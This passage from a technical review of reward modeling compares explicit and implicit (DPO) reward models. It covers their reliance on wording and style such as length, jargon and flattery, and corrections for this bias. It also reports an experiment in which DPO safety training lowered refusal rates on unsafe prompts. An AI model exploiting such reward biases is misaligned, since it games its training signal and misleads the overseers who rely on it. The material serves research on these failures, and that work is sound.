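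### Removing the softmax

*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2025 workshop paper, argues that DPO is limited because good answers are harder to generate than to recognize, its objective takes a larger model to fit, and a large vocabulary of mostly rare tokens makes learning inefficient. It proposes removing the logarithm and the softmax from the implicit reward. The abstract reports that this makes the implicit reward model more effective, but not by how much.

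The most direct way to do this is to replace each log-probability with the token's raw score:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \sum_k \Big( \langle \mathbf{U}_{y_k}, \mathbf{h}_{x,y_{<k}}\rangle - \langle \mathbf{U}^{\text{ref}}_{y_k}, \mathbf{h}^{\text{ref}}_{x,y_{<k}}\rangle \Big).$$

Raw scores don't have to add up to any particular total, so the model no longer needs a value function. In the two-word example, it could give "less" a reward of 1 and every opening a reward of 0. An improvement from using raw scores would therefore be consistent with the idea that the implicit reward model's target is too complicated.

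It would also fit part of the token-level explanation. With a frozen backbone, the coefficient $\rho$ from the learning dynamics reduces to its first term, which is 1 for matching tokens and 0 for different ones. Raising the score of "yes" no longer lowers the probability of "certainly", so the negative coefficients disappear. But it doesn't raise the score of "certainly" either, because each token still has its own row. For one-token answers, the change doesn't affect the comparison between two responses, since the softmax denominators cancel anyway.

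A general improvement therefore doesn't favor either explanation. A test on paraphrases would be more informative. If the complicated target were the whole problem, removing the softmax should make the implicit model do as well as the explicit one. If the separate rows were the problem, removing the softmax might stop the model from ranking new wording in reverse order, but its accuracy would stay near chance when all the words are new.

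The fix also means that the trained model, though it still produces text, is no longer the optimal policy for its own reward, which is the property DPO was designed to provide. The workshop paper proposes using the fix in methods such as PRIME, which need an implicit reward model only to compute rewards.

### The sum over positions and the reference model

Razin and colleagues found that explicit reward models keep their advantage when they average the hidden representations over all positions, and also when the implicit reward has no reference model.

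The first result is compatible with both explanations. The explicit model in Shi and colleagues' theorem also sums contributions from every position, and it avoids the value function because it has no softmax.

The second result might seem to count against the complicated target, since the reference model is what complicates it. But removing the reference model doesn't remove the value function. If the reward is $\beta \ln \pi(y|x)$, the recursion becomes

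$$q(y_{\leq t}) = \beta \ln \sum_s e^{q(y_{\leq t},\,s)/\beta},$$

which still depends on all possible continuations. In the two-word example, the target does become simpler, because each opening has one good and one bad continuation and therefore the same value. It also moves further from the starting point. After "Definitely", the model would have to raise the probability of "less" from 0.1 to 0.73, and it would have to ignore everything it had learned about which words usually follow which. So the gap could remain under this explanation too.

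Swamy and colleagues found that a reference model makes the ranking worse. This is consistent with a gap remaining without one if the reference model causes the smaller part of the gap and the token-by-token formula causes the rest.

How much the reference matters may depend on the task. In summarization, the initial reward without the reference is the log-probability from a model already fine-tuned on summaries, so it may favor good summaries before preference training starts. Subtracting the reference removes any such advantage. In general chat, log-probability also penalizes long answers, which could cancel the benefit. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the different values of $\beta$ that Swamy and colleagues used could also have contributed.

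### Predictions that would separate the explanations

A complicated target and a reliance on particular tokens could both be at work, but they predict different results in some experiments:

| Experiment | If the complicated target causes the gap | If reliance on tokens causes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| One-token responses, tested on unseen words | No gap, because $q^*$ equals the reward | A large gap |
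| Longer responses, tested on familiar words in new combinations | A gap that shrinks with more data | Little or no gap |
| The same preference pairs, with a reference model whose openings differ more in value | A larger gap | No change |
| Softmax removed, tested on paraphrases with new words | The gap closes | Accuracy stays near chance with a frozen backbone |

The theorem about unseen tokens is relevant to the first experiment because it proves that explicit and implicit reward models can differ on one-token responses, so a gap can arise without any value function.

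The Hamiltonian cycle experiment comes close to the second, because every response contained the same ten numbers. The value function for this task is extremely complicated, since computing it requires knowing how likely the reference model is to extend each partial route to a full cycle. The implicit models never produced a cycle, so they had hardly learned the function, but they ranked almost all the new pairs correctly. A complicated target is evidently not enough to cause a gap in ranking, at least when an incorrect response contains several detectable mistakes.

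Online DPO lost nearly all its advantage in Swamy and colleagues' experiment with two-word summaries. This is better evidence that an implicit reward model has to fit a more complicated target, but the experiment compared policies rather than rankings.

The third experiment would be the cleanest. One could fine-tune the reference model so that some openings usually lead to good answers and others to bad ones, without changing the preference pairs. The explicit model should start from the same fine-tuned network, so that both models begin with the same hidden representations. If the implicit model's accuracy fell much further than the explicit model's, the value function would be the likely reason.

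None of these experiments would explain why implicit models do better on mathematics and code after chat training, since a harder target should hurt them there too.

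## When do explicit reward models also learn wording and style, and what corrects it?

An explicit reward model learns wording and style when these predict the preferred response in its training data and have a large effect on the hidden representation. The linear head can use anything the representation contains, and the Bradley-Terry loss does not favor meaning over style when both fit the data. Researchers have traced this reliance to the training signal, the base model, the preference data and the head, and have proposed corrections for each. Most of these corrections reduce the effect of style on the reward but do little to help the model choose between two answers written in the same style.

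### Responses that look alike teach little

The Bradley-Terry gradient for the linear head has the size

$$\|\nabla_{\mathbf{u}}\, \ell\| = g\,\|\mathbf{h}_{x,y^+} - \mathbf{h}_{x,y^-}\|.$$

Here $g$ is the same measure of prediction error as in the learning dynamics. The other factor is the distance between the two hidden representations, which is unrelated to that error. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2026) argues that this distance causes training to underweight some of the most instructive pairs.

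Suppose the rejected basil answer were "No, yellow leaves usually mean too little water." It differs from the chosen answer by one word, so a head can only separate the two by their meaning. But if the backbone places them a tenth as far apart as the original pair, the gradient is a tenth as large for the same $g$. By the explicit dynamics equation, one step then widens the pair's reward difference by $\eta g\,\|\mathbf{h}_{x,y^+} - \mathbf{h}_{x,y^-}\|^2$, a hundredth as much as for the original pair.

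The formula is exact for the head. For the backbone, Xie and colleagues assume that two responses with similar hidden representations also have similar derivatives of those representations with respect to the parameters. If the derivatives differ by at most $L$ times the distance, the whole gradient satisfies

$$\|\nabla \ell\| \leq g\,\sqrt{1 + L^2\|\mathbf{u}\|^2}\;\|\mathbf{h}_{x,y^+} - \mathbf{h}_{x,y^-}\|.$$

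This is only an upper bound, so it doesn't guarantee that pairs with large distances have large gradients. In measurements, however, the gradient grew with the distance among pairs with nearly the same prediction error. In RewardBench, the reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the smallest gradients on average. A typical reasoning pair consists of a correct program and a copy with one logical error.

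The proposed correction, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by

$$\frac{\mu}{\|\mathbf{h}_{x,y^+} - \mathbf{h}_{x,y^-}\|},$$

where $\mu$ is a running average of the distances in recent batches. The head's gradient then has the size $\mu g$ at any distance. Xie and colleagues tested this with two base models and two datasets of 80,000 preference pairs each. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning pairs in percent:

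| Base model | Training data | Ordinary loss | NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Unified-Feedback | 75.4 | 80.7 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Unified-Feedback | 71.7 | 76.9 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | Skywork | 77.5 | 80.7 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Skywork | 67.1 | 74.6 |

NormBT's average gain is 5.3 points on reasoning and between one and two points over all four RewardBench categories. Xie and colleagues tuned the learning rate for the ordinary loss, so the comparison is reasonably fair. Without the running average, however, reasoning accuracy for Gemma on Unified-Feedback fell to 65.0%, ten points below the ordinary loss. Gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update, reached 78.0%, a gain about half as large as NormBT's.

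NormBT also does little to reduce a reward model's bias toward elaborate style. The RM-Bench benchmark presents each answer in a short version, a detailed version, and a detailed version with Markdown formatting. The better answer has the more elaborate style in Easy pairs, the same style as the worse answer in Normal pairs, and the less elaborate style in Hard pairs. NormBT raised accuracy on the Hard pairs from 29.5% to 32.5%, so the model still chose the worse answer in about two-thirds of them.

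With long enough training, weights like these shouldn't change the direction that a linear head on a frozen backbone learns. The influence of the closest pairs keeps growing until it outweighs any fixed positive weights, so gradient descent approaches the same max-margin direction with or without them. The head's distance bias therefore comes from stopping early, as all practical runs do.

With the implicit formula, by contrast, the gradient with respect to the unembedding matrix for one-token answers has size $\sqrt{2}\,g\beta\,\|\mathbf{h}_x\|$, however similar the two answers are in meaning. In longer responses, the terms for a shared opening cancel, but the first token that differs contributes a term of full size. This might be one reason implicit models did better on code after chat training, since a single wrong symbol can break a program, but nobody has tested this explanation.

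### Values inherited from the base model

Two explicit reward models with the same formula, loss and dataset can still differ because they start from different pretrained networks. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, measured this with questions that have no correct answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They compared the rewards that ten leading reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, gave to one-word answers.

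Word lists from psychology turned the word rankings into a measure of values. One list covers agency, meaning individual goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and another covers communion, meaning relationships with others ("love", "family", "friendship"). Across 27 versions of the question, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed across 27 versions that asked for the worst thing. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations, a medium effect.

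This result is easy to overstate because the Llama models also favored communion among their ten highest-reward words, averaging 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. The Gemma models had five communion words and no agency words.

The underlying language models already show the same split before any reward training, in the probabilities they assign to these words. Christian and colleagues also treated the log-ratio of two language models' probabilities as an implicit reward, with Gemma as the reference model and Llama as the trained one. The raw log-ratio is largest for nonsense tokens that neither model would produce, so they multiplied it by the average of the two probabilities. With this weighting, "Freedom" scored highest of all tokens and "Love" scored lowest or second lowest. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 combinations of model sizes they tried.

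These ten reward models had different developers and training data, so the researchers also trained their own. They started from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same preference pairs and settings for both. With 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap between the two models shrank during the first third of training and then stayed about the same.

For these two base models, the gap shrank as the training subset of Unified-Feedback grew from 13,000 to 106,000 preference pairs, and removing most of it took roughly 100,000. More data did not help with Qwen 2.5, which favors communion even more than Gemma does. The gap between the Qwen and Llama reward models did not narrow during training on Skywork, and it remained with 106,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback.

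This is the same kind of underdetermination as in the two-weight example. Preference data about houseplants and programs contain almost no information about whether love is better than freedom, so the reward for each word depends on where the backbone places it relative to the training responses. Christian and colleagues tracked training with a single question and mostly one-word answers, which are unlike the long responses in preference data. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in answers of two and nine tokens, but it is still unclear how much the inherited values affect rankings of full-length answers.

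### Style cues in the preference data

Long answers are often more thorough, so a correlation between length and reward in natural data doesn't show whether the model responds to length or quality. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses rewritten answers to separate quality from five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to each of 100 questions to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The two rewritten versions form the test pair, so any side effects of rewriting should be present in both.

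Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Four explicit reward models, all trained on Skywork data, disagreed with that majority on 39.4% of the pairs on average. The features differed a good deal:

- For jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs.
- The models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, which was also more often than people did.
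- They preferred the list 89.5% of the time, but so did people, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of pairs.
- Flattery appealed to the reward models slightly less than to people. General language models used as judges chose the flattering answer in about 75% to 85% of cases, compared with about half for people.

The clearest faults of these reward models were therefore jargon and vagueness.

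Some of the cues are more common in the chosen responses in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one response used a list, that response was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude from this that the models amplify small imbalances in the data.

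Part of this amplification comes from turning rewards into choices. A reward model that learned the jargon cue exactly as strongly as the data justify would give jargon a bonus of $\ln(0.544/0.456) \approx 0.18$, which any real difference in quality would outweigh. But when two answers differ only in jargon, the model would pick the one with jargon every time. The rewritten pairs therefore show the sign of the model's weight on a cue, but not whether that weight is large enough to matter in ordinary comparisons.

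To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which only the rejected response has the feature. They took Skywork pairs in which neither response had it and used GPT-4o to rewrite the rejected response to include it. In the linear example with wording and meaning, this adds pairs with the difference $(-a, b)$ to pairs with the difference $(a, b)$. If there are equally many of each, their sum is proportional to $(0, b)$, so the first step gives wording no weight. The counterexamples in the earlier grammar experiments worked in a similar way.

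After fine-tuning on the new pairs, average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and accuracy on RewardBench barely changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The models had not favored lists or flattery more than people did, so penalizing these features overcorrected. A developer needs human judgments for each feature before deciding which to correct.

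### Rewording as a broader test

Testing five chosen features can miss others. *reWordBench* (2025) instead transforms RewardBench inputs in many ways that should preserve either the meaning or the ranking, including paraphrases and edits specific to code, mathematics and safety prompts. All the leading RewardBench models it tested were brittle under these changes. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which uses reWordBench to compare training methods, describes the drops in accuracy as large even for minor edits.

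Explicit reward models handled unseen wording better than implicit ones in the experiments of Razin and colleagues, but the best-performing reward models of the time were still quite sensitive to wording on reWordBench. The benchmark uses machine-learning models to transform some inputs, with only small manual checks, so a few of the drops in performance may reflect changes in meaning. A simple regularizer made the reward models more consistent, and using them in alignment also produced better outputs, according to automatic judges.

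### Preserving the pretrained features

If fine-tuning distorts features that were already good, one remedy is to preserve them. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) introduced an early version of this, the Generalizable Reward Model (GRM). GRM keeps the language model's original output layer alongside the new reward head and adds a loss term that keeps the hidden representations useful for generating text.

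Later benchmark tables suggest that this helps, though they compare finished models trained on different data. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) lists a score of 87.0 on RewardBench for a GRM based on Llama 3 8B and 84.7 for an ordinary reward model on the same base. On RM-Bench's Hard pairs, the GRM variants in the paper's table score between 45.1% and 48.6%, which is still below chance.

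Preserving the pretrained features could also preserve the values that come with them. Christian and colleagues found a large gap in agency and communion between GRMs built on Llama and Gemma, even after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. In their own models, about 100,000 pairs were enough to remove most of the gap. They suspect that the GRMs' regularizer preserved it, but they did not test the regularizer separately from the difference in data.

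Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, raise a more general objection to rich features. Let $\bar{p}$ be the share of annotators who prefer one response to another, and let $\tilde{p}$ be the average of $\bar{p}$ over all pairs that the representation can't tell apart. The amount by which a reward model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss is then

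$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{KL}(\bar{p}\,\|\,\tilde{p})\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\text{KL}(\tilde{p}\,\|\,\sigma(\Delta r))\big],$$

where $\Delta r$ is the reward difference. The first term is the information that the representation discards. The second is the cost of describing the remaining preferences with a single number per response. A richer representation reduces the first term but can increase the second, because it reveals preferences that contradict each other.

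For example, suppose two thirds of annotators prefer answer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. To match all three preferences, a reward model would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A, each by $\ln 2$, which is impossible. The cycle isn't visible in a representation that can't distinguish A from C.

But hiding the cycle doesn't improve the reward model. In this example, the best reward function gives all three answers the same reward under either representation, and the total loss is the same. With unlimited data, extra features can't make the loss worse if the head can ignore them. On real preference data, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest loss at an intermediate number of dimensions, probably because of limited data or limits on the head. Both are good practical reasons not to keep every feature. Dong and colleagues also prove a version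 of their result for DPO.

### Penalizing measured shortcuts

Another option is to measure the cues and penalize the reward model for using them. Ye and colleagues do this with a method called PRISM. They measure length and variety of vocabulary with simple rules, and have GPT-4o rate responses for qualities such as flattery. For each pair, $K$ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher the more alike the two responses are on these measures. The loss is

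$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-) - \lambda_1 K\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \text{corr}(r, \Phi_j)^2,$$

where $\text{corr}(r, \Phi_j)$ is the correlation between the rewards and the $j$-th measure within a batch.

The term with $K$ requires a wider reward difference when two responses are alike in style, so it gives such pairs more influence, much as NormBT does for pairs with similar representations. But Ye and colleagues keep $\lambda_1$ at 0.1 or below, so the term can multiply a pair's gradient by at most $e^{0.1}$, an increase of about 11%. The correlation penalty presumably accounts for most of the method's effect. Oddly, the penalized qualities include helpfulness, which a reward model ought to track.

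PRISM scored 87.8 on RewardBench and 71.0 on RM-Bench, slightly ahead of the models it was compared with. On RM-Bench, its rewards had near-zero correlations with length, tone and flattery, while an ordinary reward model's rewards correlated strongly with length. But PRISM was right on 90.6% of the Easy pairs and only 46.9% of the Hard ones, about the same as an ordinary Skywork model of the same size (89.0% and 46.6%). A correlation across all responses can be close to zero while style still decides many comparisons between two answers to the same prompt.

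### Reweighting the training pairs

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) specify which test losses should rise or fall, then calculate which training pairs to emphasize. They don't specify the cue.

They first train an ordinary reward model, in this case Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters on 74,508 Skywork pairs. Next they add noise to further training steps to collect many slightly different versions of the model. For training pair $j$ and test loss $\phi$, they compute the susceptibility

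$$\chi_j(\phi) = -\text{Cov}\big(\phi,\; \ell_j - L\big),$$

where $\ell_j$ is the loss on that pair, $L$ is the average training loss, and the covariance runs over the collected versions. If versions that do better on pair $j$ also tend to do better on the Hard pairs, the susceptibility is negative, and giving pair $j$ more weight should lower the Hard loss.

They then solve for the smallest change in weights that moves the test losses in the desired direction, which is up for Easy pairs and down for Normal and Hard pairs. Finally they retrain the model with the new weights. About 5% of the weights came out negative, and for those pairs they swapped the chosen and rejected responses. A finer version sets a separate target for each subject and difficulty, 15 in all. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs:

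| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Three targets | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Fifteen targets | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With three targets, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on the Hard pairs and fell by 14.0 on the Easy pairs. It fell slightly on the Normal pairs, which are the best test of whether the model became better at judging content because style can't help or hurt there. So the reweighting made the model rely less on style without making it a better judge. In chat, the reweighting almost removed the influence of style, with accuracy of 65.5% on Easy pairs and 65.9% on Hard ones, but it changed nothing on code.

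As a severe side effect, accuracy on the Easy pairs dropped from 96.3% to 52.2% for harmless prompts that a model should answer instead of refusing. Because each training pair has its own weight, Wang and colleagues could look for the cause, and they found 2,112 pairs in which a full answer beats a short refusal. The method had given these pairs very low weights because the better response is much longer. Setting those weights back to 1 undid about two thirds of the damage and left the gain on the Hard pairs intact.

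The weights also worked for other sizes of the same base model. They improved accuracy on the Hard pairs by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 points for Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B. This fits the evidence on inherited values, since a model's pretrained features seem to partly determine which pairs teach it to rely on style.

Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to set the method's targets and to measure its success, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither benchmark is a held-out test. Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips.

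### Editing the reward head

The cheapest correction leaves the data and the backbone alone. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, change only the vector $\mathbf{u}$ of a finished reward model. They first train detectors that estimate attributes such as length, confidence, formatting and flattery from the hidden representation. If $z$ is a detector's output and $\mathbf{c} = \text{Cov}(\mathbf{h}, z)$ is the direction in which hidden representations tend to move as the attribute increases, the edited head is

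$$\mathbf{u}' = \mathbf{u} - \lambda\, \frac{\langle \mathbf{u}, \mathbf{c}\rangle}{\|\mathbf{c}\|^2}\, \mathbf{c}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the new head is perpendicular to $\mathbf{c}$, so the covariance between the reward and the detector's output, $\langle \mathbf{u}', \mathbf{c}\rangle$, is exactly zero on the data used to compute $\mathbf{c}$. For each attribute, Liu and colleagues choose the $\lambda$ that changes the rewards most without lowering accuracy on held-out Skywork pairs by more than a fixed amount. For a new dataset, they select the attributes that influence its rewards most, which requires responses but no preference labels.

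Liu and colleagues edited five reward models with up to 8 billion parameters and tested them on three benchmarks that focus on such biases. Average accuracy rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench's Hard pairs, from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench, and from 32.8% to 50.8% on a set of human comparisons in which style conflicts with the preferred answer. Two methods that retrain the model improved accuracy less on average. Language models trained against an edited reward model also gave shorter and less flattering responses than those trained against the original.

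An average of 50.8% is about chance, so on the human comparisons the edit mostly removed a misleading preference. The RM-Bench result is more informative. The edit left the backbone unchanged, so its hidden representation already contained enough information to rank more of these pairs correctly. At least part of these models' reliance on style therefore came from the head, not the features. Liu and colleagues did not report accuracy on pairs in which style agrees with quality, where the reweighted models of Wang and colleagues lost the most accuracy.

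### Would the corrections work for implicit reward models?

None of these experiments applied its correction to an implicit reward model. Ye and colleagues did train policies with DPO, but on preferences that their explicit model had labeled. The corrections also leave the formula for the reward unchanged. The ones that act on parts specific to the explicit parameterization are the hardest to transfer:

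| Correction | What it acts on | Could it carry over to an implicit model? |
|---|---|---|
| NormBT | Weight of each pair in the loss, based on hidden representations | Only with a different measure of distance |
| More preference data | Data | Yes |
| Counterfactual pairs | Data | Yes |
| Hidden-state regularization | Features, through a second output layer | Partly; an implicit model already uses that layer |
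| PRISM | Loss | Yes; it needs only rewards and measured cues |
| Susceptibility reweighting | Weight of each pair in the loss, based on test losses | Yes, with new weights |
| Head editing | The linear head | No, since there is no single head to edit |

Head editing should work for a generative reward model, because the difference between the rows for "Yes" and "No" acts as its head.

Even when a correction carries over to an implicit model, the model may learn something narrower from it. For example, the rejected answer in a counterfactual pair might say "hemodynamic homeostasis" where "healthy blood pressure" would do. An explicit model can learn from this pair to lower the reward of jargon in general, if its hidden representation encodes whether text is jargon. An implicit model lowers the probability of those words, and the learning dynamics give little reason to expect the same for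 technical terms it hasn't seen. One could check this by training both types on the same counterfactual pairs and testing them on jargon from a field the pairs don't cover.

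## What does this predict for direct preference optimization?

If implicit reward models rely on particular tokens, DPO should teach a policy preferences that hold mainly for the wording used in the training data. It should also shift probability to responses that don't appear in the training comparisons. Researchers have confirmed the second prediction, and in one experiment the shift made a model answer unsafe prompts far more often. They have tested the first only on the probabilities of prewritten responses, not on the text the trained policy generates.

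### A ranking error is a change in the policy

An explicit reward model's mistakes have no effect until someone uses its rewards. In DPO, the reward model is the policy, and the difference between two implicit rewards is $\beta$ times the change in the log-odds between the two responses since training began. If the better response has the lower reward, training has therefore raised the odds of the worse response relative to it. The implicit reward models that Razin and colleagues trained are DPO policies, so their accuracy figures measure how often training moved these odds in the right direction. After training on 2,000 chat pairs, the odds had moved in the wrong direction for 35% of unseen pairs and for 42% of the same pairs after paraphrasing.

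This doesn't mean the policies gave bad answers that often, because a policy may almost never write either paraphrase, and then the odds between them hardly matter. A direct test would sample responses from the policy and check whether they are still good when their wording differs from the training data.

When the rewards of both responses fall together, an explicit reward model is unharmed, since only the difference between the two rewards matters. In DPO, the same fall means that both responses have become less likely, and the lost probability has to go to other responses.

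### How the chosen response can become less likely

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a decrease in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the loss also decreases. For example, the chosen response's probability might fall from 0.2 to 0.1 and the rejected response's from 0.1 to 0.01. The loss is lower because the ratio of chosen to rejected probability has risen from 2 to 10, but the total probability of all other responses has also risen, from 0.7 to 0.89. The displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

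The simplest explanation comes from Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*. Write $\nabla^+$ and $\nabla^-$ for the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. One small DPO step changes the two log-probabilities by approximately

$$\Delta \ln \pi(y^+|x) \approx \eta g\beta\big(\|\nabla^+\|^2 - \langle\nabla^+,\nabla^-\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta \ln \pi(y^-|x) \approx \eta g\beta\big(\langle\nabla^+,\nabla^-\rangle - \|\nabla^-\|^2\big).$$

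This is the learning dynamics equation applied to the training responses instead of an unseen one. Yuan and colleagues use the term "gradient entanglement" for the coupling through the inner product. Suppose the chosen gradient has length 1, the rejected gradient has length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. The inner product is then 1.2, so the chosen log-probability changes in proportion to $1 - 1.2 = -0.2$ and the rejected one in proportion to $1.2 - 4 = -2.8$. Both responses lose probability, but the margin grows because the rejected log-probability falls more.

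The chosen response's log-probability can fall only if the rejected gradient is longer than the chosen one, which Yuan and colleagues often observed. If the chosen gradient is longer, both log-probabilities can rise. In their experiments on summaries of Reddit posts, both tended to rise with Mistral 7B and to fall with Llama 3 8B.

Words that the two responses share can cause much of this coupling. Suppose both responses end in the same phrase, and the model gives a word in that phrase a probability of 0.9 after the chosen opening and 0.6 after the rejected one. DPO pushes the word's probability up in the first context and down in the second, and the downward push is four times as strong because the model was less certain there. If the two contexts are so similar that they share their token scores, the word becomes less likely in both.

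Yuan and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 to label the sentiment of tweets. When the answers were just "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen answer became more likely. When both answers ended with the same words, such as "sentiment based on my judgement", the chosen answer became less likely, and its probability fell further with the longer ending. The gradients of the two contrasting words pointed in opposing directions, while those of the shared words were closely aligned. These results only partly match the theory, because by the inequality above, the chosen answer should have become more likely even with the shared endings. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the small-step approximation was too loose.

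### Displacement with a single token

Shared endings can't be the only cause, because Razin, Malladi and colleagues found displacement with one-token answers. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, and then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest drop during training, averaged over runs:

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
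|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |

With a frozen backbone, the chosen token could not become less likely, because the earlier formula for one-token answers gives it a change proportional to $1 + \pi(y^-|x) - \pi(y^+|x)$, which is never negative. But when the backbone is trained, the hidden representation $\mathbf{h}_x$ also moves, in the direction $\mathbf{U}_{y^+} - \mathbf{U}_{y^-}$. If the two tokens have similar rows in $\mathbf{U}$, the subtraction removes what they share, which may be most of their meaning.

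Suppose the rows for "No" and "Never" differ only in one coordinate, where "Yes" has the value 1, "No" has −1 and "Never" has −2. Training moves the hidden representation in the positive direction of this coordinate. If the three tokens start with probabilities of 0.1, 0.85 and 0.05, this movement changes their log-probabilities in proportion to +1.85, −0.15 and −1.15. "No" becomes more likely relative to "Never", which lowers the loss, but "Yes" gains the most. Changes to the rows themselves raise the probability of "No", so whether it rises or falls overall depends on which effect is larger.

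The same mechanism could help an implicit reward model with unseen words when the training answers are "yes" and "no". It goes wrong here because both answers in the preference pair are ways of saying no.

The shift to the opposite meaning didn't last in these runs. In OLMo-1B, "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average after 5 steps, but after 25 steps nearly all the gains had gone to other spellings of "no". In every Llama 3 8B run that Razin, Malladi and colleagues kept, "Sure" itself was among the tokens with the largest gains after 25 steps. Displacement can therefore reverse the meaning of a policy's answer during training, but the experiment doesn't show that the policy ends up with the wrong answer.

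### A score for finding harmful pairs

For longer responses, Razin, Malladi and colleagues derived a close relative of the implicit dynamics equation. On UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, another public preference dataset, its coefficients were mostly positive. Setting them all to one gives the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES} = \big\langle \mathbf{s}^+, \mathbf{s}^-\big\rangle - \|\mathbf{s}^+\|^2, \qquad \mathbf{s}^{\pm} = \sum_k \mathbf{h}_{x,\,y^{\pm}_{<k}}.$$

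Apart from the sign, this score is the entanglement formula with summed hidden representations in place of gradients. A higher score predicts a larger drop in the chosen response's probability, and computing the score takes only one forward pass over the data.

To test the score, they picked groups of 512 pairs at five score levels, from lowest to highest, and trained a separate model on each group. On UltraFeedback, the score ranked the groups perfectly by displacement for every model they tried. Training on the highest-scoring pairs caused severe displacement, while training on the lowest-scoring pairs made the chosen responses more likely. Two other similarity measures, the edit distance between the two responses and the inner product of their final hidden representations, failed to predict displacement.

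Shared words clearly matter in constructed answers such as the sentiment labels. But in ordinary chat data, edit distance, which measures word overlap, predicts likelihood displacement less well than a score that ignores which tokens occur, and this complicates the token-level account. So although likelihood displacement is a consequence of the implicit formula, it isn't good evidence that implicit reward models rely on particular tokens.

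Negative coefficients may be one reason implicit models misranked nearly all the paraphrases in the small experiment with agreeing and disagreeing answers. If the coefficients between natural responses and their paraphrases are mostly positive, like those above, such reversals should be rare in chat data. The 42% figure for chat paraphrases fits this.

Explicit reward models and DPO seem to call for opposite treatment of similar pairs. NormBT improved explicit reward models by giving more weight to pairs with similar final representations, but the same change could increase displacement in DPO. However, similarity is measured differently in the two cases, so a pair can count as similar on one measure and not on the other.

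### When training to refuse makes a model comply

Razin, Malladi and colleagues then looked for displacement in safety training. They took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and sampled two responses from each model to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. A judge model labeled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred. If both or neither were refusals, a small reward model, PairRM, chose between them. The researchers then used DPO to train each model on its own pairs, aiming only to make it refuse unsafe requests.

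The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on held-out prompts. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses in the preference pair were refusals. As with "No" and "Never", the preference in these pairs was only about how to refuse, and some of the probability shifted to compliant responses.

Two changes prevented the drop. One was to add a term to the loss that directly raises the likelihood of the chosen response. The other was to train on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, after adjusting the scores for length because a long rejected response inflates them. Filtering raised refusal rates more than the extra term did. The table gives the average change in the log-probability of the chosen responses:

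| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with the likelihood term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose most |

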